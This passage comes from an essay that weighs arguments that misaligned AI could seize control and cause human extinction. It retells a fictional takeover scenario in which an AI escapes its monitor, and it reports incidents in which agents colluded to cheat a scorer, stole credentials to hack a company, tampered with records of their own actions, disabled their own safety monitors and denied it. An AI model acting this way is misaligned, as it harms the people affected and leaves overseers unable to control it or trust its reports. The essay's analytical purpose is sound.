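The best replies to the sceptics add assumptions about the AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that companies have strong incentives to build AI with *open-ended* goals, which have no limit in time or space. Extreme power would help much more with an open-ended goal such as "maximise pleasure" than with a limited one such as "have fun tonight". This is their main answer to Sharadin. As they summarise him, he argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that seeking extreme power does not generally promote a goal better than seeking a moderate amount.

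They also say the argument does not require a perfect maximiser. An AI might act on competing habits, as people often do, but it would still need to plan to do difficult work, and a good planner would notice that power is useful. This is a fair reply to the objection that real systems will not maximise expected utility. It is a weaker reply to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, because an AI with many values can notice that power is useful and still have reasons not to take it.

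A simple inequality shows how these considerations fit together. Let total control be worth 1 to an AI and a failed attempt 0, and let *v* be what it expects if it leaves people in charge. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p* and costs *c*, the AI does better by trying only if

*p* − *c* > *v*

The cost *c* includes effort and any harm to things the AI values, such as people and their freedom. An AI that delivers milk might have a *v* of 0.99, because it can do nearly everything it wants without controlling anything. Even if *c* is zero, it needs a better than 99% chance of success to have a reason to try. An AI that wants to calculate as many digits of π as possible might have a *v* of 0.01, because it could calculate far more with all the world's computers. If *c* is again zero, it would have a reason to try even with a 2% chance of success.

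Now suppose both are certain to succeed. The milk AI will leave people in charge if it gives even slight weight to their freedom, since any *c* above 0.01 is enough. The π AI will do so only if *c* is above 0.99, so it would have to care about people's freedom almost as much as about everything it could gain. A little concern for people therefore protects well against an AI with modest goals but poorly against one with open-ended goals. Evidence that language models understand morality is also not enough to show that they would leave people in charge, because that depends on how much weight they give morality when the stakes are high.

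These objections refute the claim that almost any superintelligence would try to take over, whatever its goals. But an AI that plans well, has open-ended goals and gives too little weight to people's control over their future would still have a strong reason to take near-absolute power if it had a good chance of getting it. Neither the theorems nor the objections show how likely companies are to build such a system.

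## How a takeover might happen, and whether people would survive it

An AI with a strong reason to take control would still need a way to do it. It would start on somebody else's computers, with no body, money or legal rights. Accounts of takeover suggest how it could get from there to a position where people could no longer stop it.

### What an AI would need

At first, people could still turn the AI off. It would have to act secretly, so that nobody tried, or quickly enough to be out of reach before anybody did. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think a superintelligence could spread copies of itself over the internet or persuade people to leave it running. It might also offer its code to a foreign government that hoped to dominate the world.

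It would also need computing power to run its copies, money to pay for that, and people to do physical work. Those people would not have to know they were working for an AI. Eventually it would need machines to replace them. Power stations, chip factories and data centres need constant repair, so an AI that got rid of people too early would soon stop running.

People may voluntarily give an AI much of what it would need to take over. *Book Review* recalls that around 2005, sceptics doubted that anyone would be foolish enough to let a dangerous AI use the internet or control a factory. Worried researchers responded by describing elaborate ways it might hack its way out. Companies now routinely connect AI systems to the internet, and the reviewer expects investors to compete to build automated factories for them.

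An AI may be able to break into systems that nobody has given it access to. The best recent evidence is the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports on attacks by OpenAI models against Zero Energy, a simulated company network. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger defences, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in.

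*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test network in all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so neither time nor money would be much of an obstacle. Both Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute running the test had not seen in its test networks before.

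The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore shows very little about whether an AI could stay hidden, which a takeover would probably require. It also says nothing about motive, because the institute had asked the models to attack. (The Hugging Face incident earlier in 2026, in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company, is more relevant to that.)

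### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares describe one possible takeover in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company builds an AI, Sable, with a new technique that makes it much smarter when it runs on more chips. The company has it work on hard mathematics problems for 16 hours while a smaller AI monitors its reasoning. Sable drifts into a way of thinking that the monitor does not recognise and decides to escape.

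The company plans to release only a weaker version, but Sable passes on its new aims through that version's training. After the release, some copies find one another and begin to plot. They steal Sable's weights, the numbers that make up its network, and pay for computers with stolen cryptocurrency. They also recruit people, including some who believe Sable is their boyfriend.

Sable still needs people to maintain the data centres, so it does not kill everyone at this point. It also does not make itself superintelligent yet, because it is not sure that a smarter successor would share its goals. Instead, it releases a virus that seems like a mild cold but later causes cancer. People give Sable huge amounts of computing power to look for cures, and they use AI throughout the economy to make up for the lost work. Eventually Sable has enough computing power to make sure that a smarter version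 will share its goals, and it becomes superintelligent. With automated factories or nanotechnology, it no longer needs people. It then either kills everyone or expands its industry until people die as a side effect, for instance because waste heat boils the oceans.

*Book Review* objects most to the sudden jump in ability at the start of the story. The technique behind it is not especially implausible, but nothing like it seems to exist, and the rest of the story depends on it. Without it, many competing AI systems would probably improve over several years, giving companies some time to catch dangerous ones. The reviewer also thinks each dramatic twist gives readers another chance to find the whole story crazy. He prefers *AI 2027*, a scenario he worked on, in which a misaligned AI goes on sale for the usual commercial reasons and people gradually let it run the economy because it does so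 well.

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* makes a similar complaint. The reviewer accepts that a superintelligence with long-term goals could defeat humanity, but finds the book weakest on the idea that a company might accidentally build one overnight. She also thinks the book barely argues for its assumption that nobody could build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals of its own.

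Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story only as an example, so a reader who rejects one of its steps has not refuted their thesis. They think a superintelligence would have many ways to win, including some that no person would think of.

### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky often explains this with chess. An amateur who plays Stockfish cannot predict its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish does. But the amateur can confidently predict the result. If one player's Elo rating is *d* points higher, that player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

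1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Under the Elo rating system, a chess player rated 2,000 points above an opponent has an expected score of 99.999%. By the same reasoning, people might be able to predict that a superintelligence would defeat them, even if they didn't know how it would do so.

The chess analogy is a good answer to anyone who demands the exact moves an AI would make. It is a weaker argument that the AI would win, because chess ratings are based on earlier games, and there is no such record for taking over the world. Chess players can also see every piece, nothing depends on luck, and every move takes effect at once, whereas an AI planning a takeover would not know everything that governments had noticed, could not predict every accident, and would have to wait for factories to be built. The AI might also start with too few resources, just as a strong chess program can beat an ordinary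 player without its queen but cannot win with only a king.

How much luck would help people depends partly on whether the AI can retry after a failure. Suppose its plan has ten steps, and even perfect planning leaves each with a 5% chance of failure. The whole plan then has about a 60% chance of success (0.95¹⁰). If the AI can try each step twice, and the attempts are independent, this rises to about 97.5%. But if the first failure alerts people and they shut the AI down, the chance stays at about 60%, and the AI may wait for a safer opportunity.

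The Argument's reviewer instead compares people trying to trap a superintelligence to her young children, who are astonished when she works out who spilled the superglue from the glue all over the five-year-old's hands. The children cannot tell what will give them away, and people might not be able to either. Unlike chess, this comparison includes hidden information and accidents. But parents have advantages besides intelligence, since they control the money and the car keys and their children cannot switch them off.

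### Factories, rival AIs and slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a superintelligence that outwits humanity. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform the world over decades, as electricity did. Factories were slow to benefit from electric motors because their owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays for AI, especially where mistakes could kill people.

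They also distinguish intelligence from power, and argue that people can control AI systems with audits, monitoring, limits on access and automatic shut-offs even if alignment is imperfect. A company would want to see a system work reliably on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a badly misaligned AI would probably fail long before it had much power.

Proponents of the takeover argument reply that an AI that understood its situation could behave well until it had power. Adoption has also been very fast in some places. At Anthropic, AI already writes most of the code, though an AI company is hardly typical. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that AI would greatly surpass trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, which counts against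 this. However, changing someone's mind in an experiment is easier than getting them to betray their country.

Physical industry is harder to overcome. If AI systems controlled a million robots that could do any manual job, including building more robots, the robots would have to double in number about 12 times to match the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. That would take 12 years if they doubled every year, or three if they doubled every three months. An AI that only wanted to keep its own computers running would need far fewer robots, but it would still need mines, power stations and some of the most complicated factories ever built. Rendall and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the measures countries could take to protect their nuclear weapons.

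These delays matter most if people use them. People who do not know that the AI is dangerous might spend those years building its factories, which is how Sable gets most of its resources.

A misaligned AI might also have to contend with other AI systems. Bales suggests in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that if no single system were far ahead, people could ally with some against others, even if their allies were slightly less capable. This would make an attempt to seize power riskier. But the systems might cooperate with one another, particularly if they had better ways of making binding agreements than people do.

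The protection that multiple AI systems offer also depends on how different they are. If five AI monitors each miss 20% of attacks, and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss only about one attack in 3,000 (0.2⁵). If they are copies of one model and miss the same attacks, they will miss one in five. Companies have a reason to run many copies of whichever model is best, so having many AI systems may be less of a safeguard than it sounds.

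### Losing control piece by piece

A takeover may not require any AI to seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, politics and culture, without a sudden leap in AI ability or any openly hostile system. Companies and governments have to take some account of people because they depend on people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. They would have less reason to do so if AI did all the necessary work.

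Each step toward a takeover could be sensible for whoever took it. A company that let AI make its decisions might outcompete one that waited for human managers, and a government might find that AI advice improved the economy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one route to disaster, in which AI takes people's jobs until they can no longer afford what they need to survive. Making each AI obey its owner would not necessarily prevent this, because the owners might be the ones replacing people.

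Delays in industry and competition between AI systems are good arguments against a sudden takeover, but weaker ones against a gradual takeover, which requires no secrecy or war and is partly driven by competition. But people would have much longer to notice a gradual takeover and change course. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegating decisions is not the same as permanently losing control. People might keep the right to overrule AI systems, the ability to replace them, and institutions that could change the arrangement. Anyone predicting permanent disempowerment has to explain why all of these would stop working.

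*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is a real weakness, since mass unemployment might well lead voters to interrupt that progress. But voters could act only while their votes still mattered, and dependence on AI could make a reversal very difficult. A country that stopped using AI to run its hospitals and power grid would need people who still knew how to run them.

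### From takeover to extinction

The claim that a takeover would cause human extinction needs a further argument. People live in many different places and can adapt to terrible conditions, so Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating evidence of a severe disaster as evidence that everyone would die. An AI could also take control and leave people alive.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify ways in which AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans, according to who, if anyone, intends to kill. They tell a story for each:

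| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and outnumber people in the economy and at elections. Solar panels and other infrastructure for machines replace farmland, and most of the remaining people starve. |
| States | Countries let drone fleets respond automatically when an enemy crosses a line. Small clashes escalate into a world war. |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight governments, and one company releases lethal pathogens after vaccinating its own staff. |
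| Individuals | Terrorists who want to end humanity rehearse their attack in simulated worlds until it works. |
| AI | Two AI systems seize control and win a war with human help. They later use the survivors as raw material. |

The categories cover every possible case, because somebody either intends to kill or does not. Critch and Tsimerman avoid overlaps by putting each case in the first category that fits. They use "intends" broadly, so the deaths in the second story count as intentional even though the states want to kill only their enemies. The classification doesn't indicate how likely any of these cases is, but it does show that preventing a takeover would not be enough to ensure that people survive. Only the last story is a takeover by misaligned AI in the usual sense, and the first is closer to gradual disempowerment.

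In the last story, the AI systems keep the survivors comfortable and entertained as long as the economy needs people to run it, and kill them only after building enough robots to replace them. Takeover and extinction are therefore separate events. Extinction follows because the AI systems have a use for people's bodies and no reason to spare them.

An AI could have several reasons to kill people. It might want the land and energy they use, or fear that they would switch it off or build a rival. It might also kill them as a side effect of something else, such as using up the oxygen in the atmosphere. Suppose it has already taken control. Let *f* be the share of its goals it would sacrifice by leaving people enough resources and a habitable planet, and let *q* be the share it expects to lose because they might interfere. If *k* is the value it places on keeping them alive, including any use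 it has for their work, it does better by killing them only if

*f* + *q* > *k*

*f* might be large for an AI confined to Earth, but tiny for one that could collect all the sun's energy, since Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the sun's light. Even slight concern for people could then save them. But an AI with no concern for people, and no use for them, has a *k* of zero, so any gain would be a reason to kill them. Yudkowsky's comparison is that a person can't expect a billionaire to hand over $77 just because it is a negligible part of the fortune.

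The fear of interference would probably be greatest early on, when people could still fight back. Rendall and colleagues describe how this could lead to war even if both sides preferred to cooperate. People might attack for fear that the AI would gain the upper hand, and the AI might attack because it expected them to shut it down. But the AI would also be most likely to need human workers during this period. Bales notes that war harms even the winner, so trading with people might be a safer way to get their work and keep the peace. MIRI's reply, that people stopped keeping horses for transport once they had cars, applies once machines can do people's work more cheaply.

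### What people could lose and still survive

Bales distinguishes three ways in which AI could disempower people. *Domination* means AI systems have illegitimate power over people. *Incapacitation* means people lose the ability to build good lives, for example because they cannot get food, find shelter or form friendships. *Disenfranchisement* means humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

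Bales mostly sets aside how bad each would be, but some would clearly be worse than others. On some philosophers' definition, an AI that could control everyone would dominate them even if it never used that power, though their lives might hardly change. Incapacitation could cause enormous suffering without being an existential catastrophe, if people later recovered. Permanent disenfranchisement is closest to what most people in this debate mean by permanent disempowerment. It could happen while everyone was healthy and well fed, and whether it would then be a catastrophe depends on what kind of future the AI systems created and how much it matters that people choose their own.

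AI power does not automatically lead to any of these outcomes. A person who discovers a cure for cancer becomes richer and also makes other people more capable, and an AI might gain power in a similar way. Bales thinks incapacitation and disenfranchisement are much more plausible if AI systems have open-ended goals than if they have limited ones.

Very capable AI might also have less reason to control people. It would have reason to seek power over them only if it were strong enough to get it but still weak enough to need their work or be threatened by their resistance. Bales calls this the "Goldilocks zone" and leaves open whether AI would ever be in it. A system much more capable than that might leave people alone, or might change the planet so much that they could not live on it. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful,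 and that the case for expecting this is still speculative.

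## What AI systems have done so far, and how each side reads it

Nobody has yet caught an AI system trying to take over the world. But in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to break into another company's computers, and OpenAI did not find out for about a week. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. Some people see it as an early, weak version of what proponents of the extinction argument predict, while others see it as a badly run test.

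### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can hack. In each task, an agent gets software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The agents were meant to hack only inside a closed environment, without internet access or help from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had left off many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

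Some of the tasks were impossible. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of them found a way to leave messages that other agents could read, and asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. They soon worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answer. They spent most of the next few days looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate.

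Some agents identified Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data, as a possible source of more information about the scorer. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face login credentials that somebody had left exposed online, and the next day the agents broke into the company's servers. They copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

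The agents gained nothing from the attack. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they got their answers, so they could have passed days earlier by submitting what they already had.

OpenAI also missed several chances to prevent it. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet during training. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym run, and they advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can control imperfect AI with monitoring and limits on access, but monitoring only works if people turn it on and act on the alerts.

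### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

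Most agents that saw the attack joined it, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One of them went ahead anyway, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it".

Ethical concerns sometimes changed what an agent did. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed away. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using its stolen access. A third suggested using a hacked email account to ask a researcher for data, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person. The agent that objected appears to be the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials.

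A search of the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human what the other agents were doing, and none of them did. Some decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to report but did not look for one. One agent that found a leaked private key posted on the message board asking the other agents to deal with it, as if they were the proper authority.

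Some agents also ran experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others cheat. When the agent that had started the board was running out of its computing budget, it handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task. The newer agent went on to organise much of the cheating research, which continued after the early agents had stopped.

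To find out why agents had joined the attack, the investigators had an AI system label the reasons that 100 of them gave. An agent could have more than one:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining logins or computers that might be useful to the group | 66 |
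| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents aimed much of their deception at the scorer. At least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command but had actually replaced it or its output, though all the examples the investigators found were small tests. Agents very rarely reasoned about hiding anything from people. The clearest cases were misleading descriptions they attached to malicious files on Hugging Face.

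### How far to trust these findings

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read in full, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The AI readers made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The investigators did not catch them lying, but were not confident they would have noticed. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people therefore depends partly on reports from a model that had helped to cheat.

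OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators say that any omission important to their conclusions is marked in the report. They also admit that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, though they stand by what they wrote.

The most important limit is that they did not study whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The period they studied also ended on 13 July. Over the next six days, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. This part of the incident most resembles an AI gaining power over its developer, and no outside investigator has reported why the agents did it.

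### A warning shot, or a test that got out of hand

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, regards the incident as a major warning shot and perhaps the last clear one. Six months earlier, most of the publicly known cheating involved single agents that edited a test or looked up an answer. In July, more than a thousand agents ran research projects together and tried to hide what they had done. Cotra felt that this was more than half the way from the earlier cases to a full takeover.

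She expected that within six months leading AI agents would probably be *able* to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, though she was not predicting a takeover in that time. Those agents might then weaken the company's monitoring, draw in newer models and gain more control as the company handed over more of its work. But "more than half" is an impression, and nobody has a way to measure this distance. The remaining steps include the hardest ones, such as defeating governments and doing without human workers.

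Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, gave nearly the opposite reading. "It’s not gone rogue," he said in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In his view, OpenAI had given the system a task, and it had cheated to complete it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute blamed the test environment. She said in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) that an environment connected to a service for downloading software was never truly sealed.

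Woodward was speaking the day after OpenAI first admitted responsibility, before the public knew about the 1,200 agents. Later details make it harder to say that the agents simply did as they were told. Their instructions made clear that they should use only the specified flaw, although Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report does not include the exact prompt. Some agents also stopped working on their own tasks to collect whatever might help the group. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, took a position in between. He was happy to call the behaviour "rogue" because it was so far from what OpenAI intended, but he did not mean that the model had developed malicious goals.

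The best evidence for Woodward's reading is that the trouble came mainly from tasks the agents could not solve. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. In later tests, the models' tendency to attack off-limits computer systems also fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave them the instructions and software it uses in its products.

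The inequality *p* − *c* > *v*, used earlier for an AI deciding whether to seize control, also describes an agent deciding whether to cheat. An agent that thinks its task is impossible expects to get almost nothing by following the rules, so *v* is close to zero. Even a small chance of success, *p*, is then worth pursuing unless the agent cares enough about the harm, *c*. One agent considering a sacrifice reasoned similarly: "Our own utility maybe already near zero." Such desperate behaviour does not require a general desire for power.

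OpenAI itself used both descriptions on the same day. It called the incident a "warning shot" in its blog post and, in its technical report, an "outlier scenario" that needed impossible tasks, very persistent agents and messages from other agents. But these conditions may not stay rare, because companies want agents to work for days on hard problems, some of which will turn out to be impossible. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, and that the behaviour became more common as training went on. An employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while.

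### What this means for the extinction argument

Even if Woodward is right, the incident is evidence for part of the argument, which has never required an AI to be malicious. In July, agents with many different tasks all came to seek the same things, including logins, internet access, computers and information, though nobody had told them to. Instrumental convergence predicts this, and a real example is important evidence because much of the earlier case for it rested on theorems and thought experiments.

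The Hugging Face incident is not an example of catastrophic power-seeking. The agents were trying to pass a test, and some held back from doing more damage. Carlsmith's premise about power-seeking requires more than a trillion dollars of damage, and this incident caused far less.

The incident also gives some support to the claim that alignment is difficult. Many agents could tell they were doing something wrong, but this rarely stopped them. But Carlsmith's premise is about systems that look safe enough to deploy. OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the attack, and has since shut that model down. GPT-5.6 Sol had already been released, but it played a small part and was running without its usual protections.

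Evidence from July counts against the hope that if AI systems watched one another, a few honest ones might expose the rest. About 1,200 agents had that opportunity, but they came from only two models made by one company. This is therefore weak evidence about systems from competing companies, which might have less in common.

The argument also depends on whether AI will far surpass people at nearly everything, whether it could defeat a government that was trying to stop it, and whether people would survive if it did. The incident has no bearing on these premises. It also wasn't a good test of how well people can fight back, because many of the agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why.

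### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its AI agents weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks for the company, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Neither case involved hundreds of agents or a hacking test. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, describes the work as routine coding.

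The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) gives more detail on two incidents. On 3 October, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol was fixing a testing system, with instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app, when it switched off the security alerts. Three days later, an agent running GPT-6 Astra disabled its own monitor during a job that involved copying code from another project, then denied doing so in its report to the programmer.

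In the first case, the agent could easily have been too obedient, taking the ban on messages to cover alerts as well. The second case is harder to explain as innocent because of the denial, though language models also make false statements about their work by mistake. OpenAI could not tell whether the agents had followed instructions too eagerly or had a tendency to evade monitoring, and said it had no satisfying explanation. It had also seen several other agents start software with the monitoring switched off.

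These cases did far less harm than the attack on Hugging Face, but they are more worrying in one way. If agents weaken the monitoring of their own behavior during ordinary work, fixing impossible tasks and blocking secret messages will not be enough to stop them.

### Telling a task from a lasting aim

All of these agents misbehaved while working on a task, but the extinction argument also depends on an AI having a lasting aim that gives it a reason to gain control and keep it. An agent whose only goal is to finish a job may break rules and steal passwords, but it has no use for the passwords once the job is done, whereas an agent with a lasting aim would want to keep them whatever its job.

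Researchers could try to tell these explanations apart by repeating the July test in a properly sealed environment and convincing some of the agents that their answers had already passed. If those agents stopped looking for logins, they had probably only wanted to pass, but if they kept collecting them, the task would no longer explain why. The original incident can't settle this, because the agents wrongly believed they still had to fool the scorer.

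Other observations would also help:

| Possible sign of a lasting aim | What is known about the agents in July |
|---|---|
| They give up success at their task to gain or keep power | Some gave it up, but to help other agents cheat |
| They hide from people as well as from the scorer | Rarely, as far as the investigators could tell |
| They prepare to regain access if people shut them out | When Hugging Face did so, some waited or reported that their logins had failed |
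| They try to shape the goals of later models | The investigators did not report any such attempt |
| Agents on unrelated tasks work toward the same end without contact | The investigation did not look for a wider pattern |

On this evidence, the July agents look much more like desperate test-takers than like systems with a plan to take control. But a capable AI that had such a plan would try not to show any of these signs. Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much their absence should count:

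odds of a lasting aim after seeing no signs = odds before × P(no signs | lasting aim) / P(no signs | no lasting aim)

Suppose an investigation would find no signs of a lasting aim 95% of the time if the agents had none, and 50% of the time if they had one. Finding no signs would then cut the odds of a lasting aim roughly in half. If agents with a lasting aim could hide it well enough to leave no signs 90% of the time, the odds would fall by only about 5%. As AI systems get better at concealment, finding no signs becomes weaker evidence that they have no lasting aim.

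A group of agents could also have a lasting aim that none of its members has. The July agents took on goals from one another and passed unfinished work to newer agents. If a company ran thousands of agents continuously and let them share notes, a project might go on for months even though each agent aimed only to finish its current job. The July agents were not very good at this. They overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to stop, and activity fell sharply once the main organisers were gone. A better-organised group might be dangerous even if no single agent in it aimed for lasting power.

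### Why METR thought the risk was still low

The companies' own safety assessments face the same problem of showing that an AI has no hidden aim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. If they did have such misalignment, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report lists several ways its assessment could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

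Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, give METR's view of this argument. Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models in July was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggests.

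This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked its publication. It asked for no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

A sceptic can fairly cite METR's agreement that the risk was low. But safety that depends on the models' limited ability is temporary when companies are working to make them more capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. It also said they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that can automate AI research.

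## What an analogy can prove: evolution, apes and conquerors

Experiments on current AI systems cannot settle what a superintelligence would do, so proponents of the extinction argument also use analogies from evolution and history. Natural selection favors reproduction, yet it produced people who use contraception. Humans now largely decide whether gorillas survive. A few hundred Spaniards overthrew the Inca Empire. These comparisons help people imagine the danger, but it is less clear how much evidence they provide that it is real.

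### How an argument from analogy works

In an argument from analogy, someone notes that a source and a target share some known features, and infers that the target also has a further feature of the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Benjamin Franklin, who in 1749 listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, such as colour, a crooked path and the power to melt metals. Pointed metal rods attracted laboratory electricity, so Franklin thought they would probably attract lightning too, and he called for an experiment to find out.

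Franklin was right, but a long list of shared features does not make an argument strong. Some features are irrelevant, and others count against the conclusion. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago and resembles Antarctica more closely today, but this closer resemblance makes life on Mars less likely, because cold makes life harder.

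The features that matter are the ones that produce the result. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight. On Earth this happens when the rising sun reaches the mountain tops first. Light and shadow work the same way on the moon, so he concluded that the moon has mountains. The philosopher Paul Bartha turns this idea into two conditions, which amount to a short test:

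1. What produces the result in the source?
2. Does the target have that too, with no important difference that would prevent the same result?

How much an analogy has to prove depends on its purpose. It may only *illustrate* a point argued for in another way, like MIRI's tiger that has learned not to bite. It may show that something is *possible*, and one real case can be enough, as birds were for heavier-than-air flight. Or it may be evidence that something is *likely*, and then it has to pass the test. Listeners can easily mistake one purpose for another. The psychologist Gentner (2025) explains in *Analogy* that once people see that two things share a structure, they tend to carry over the rest of that structure from one to the other. They may therefore take an illustration as evidence even if the speaker didn't intend it that way.

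### What evolution "trained" people to do

The analogy with evolution is the most important one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection favoured whatever helped people pass on their genes, but it did not produce people who care much about doing so. They like sex and sweet food, which helped their ancestors leave healthy descendants. Then people invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that a small difference between what people pursued and what helped them reproduce grew large as their technology improved. He expects something similar of AI, and thinks a system that is helpful today will probably not stay helpful once it has far more options.

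This does show that such an outcome is possible. A process that selected for one simple thing produced intelligent beings who understand what it selected for and still do something else.

Whether the same is likely to happen with AI depends on what caused it in humans. One cause is that selection acted on what people did, so any desire that led to descendants was good enough. Another is that people's options then changed much faster than selection could change their desires. Both could apply to AI. Training rewards a model's outputs, and the program that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin is a small example of the goal misgeneralisation that can result. A superintelligence would also have options that it never had in training.

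But evolution also works very indirectly, and critics think this explains most of the result. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they point out that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains far less information than the brain and nothing that a person learns. Gradient descent, the algorithm that trains neural networks, adjusts every number in the network directly. They think upbringing is a better comparison, because someone raised in a culture that universally condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

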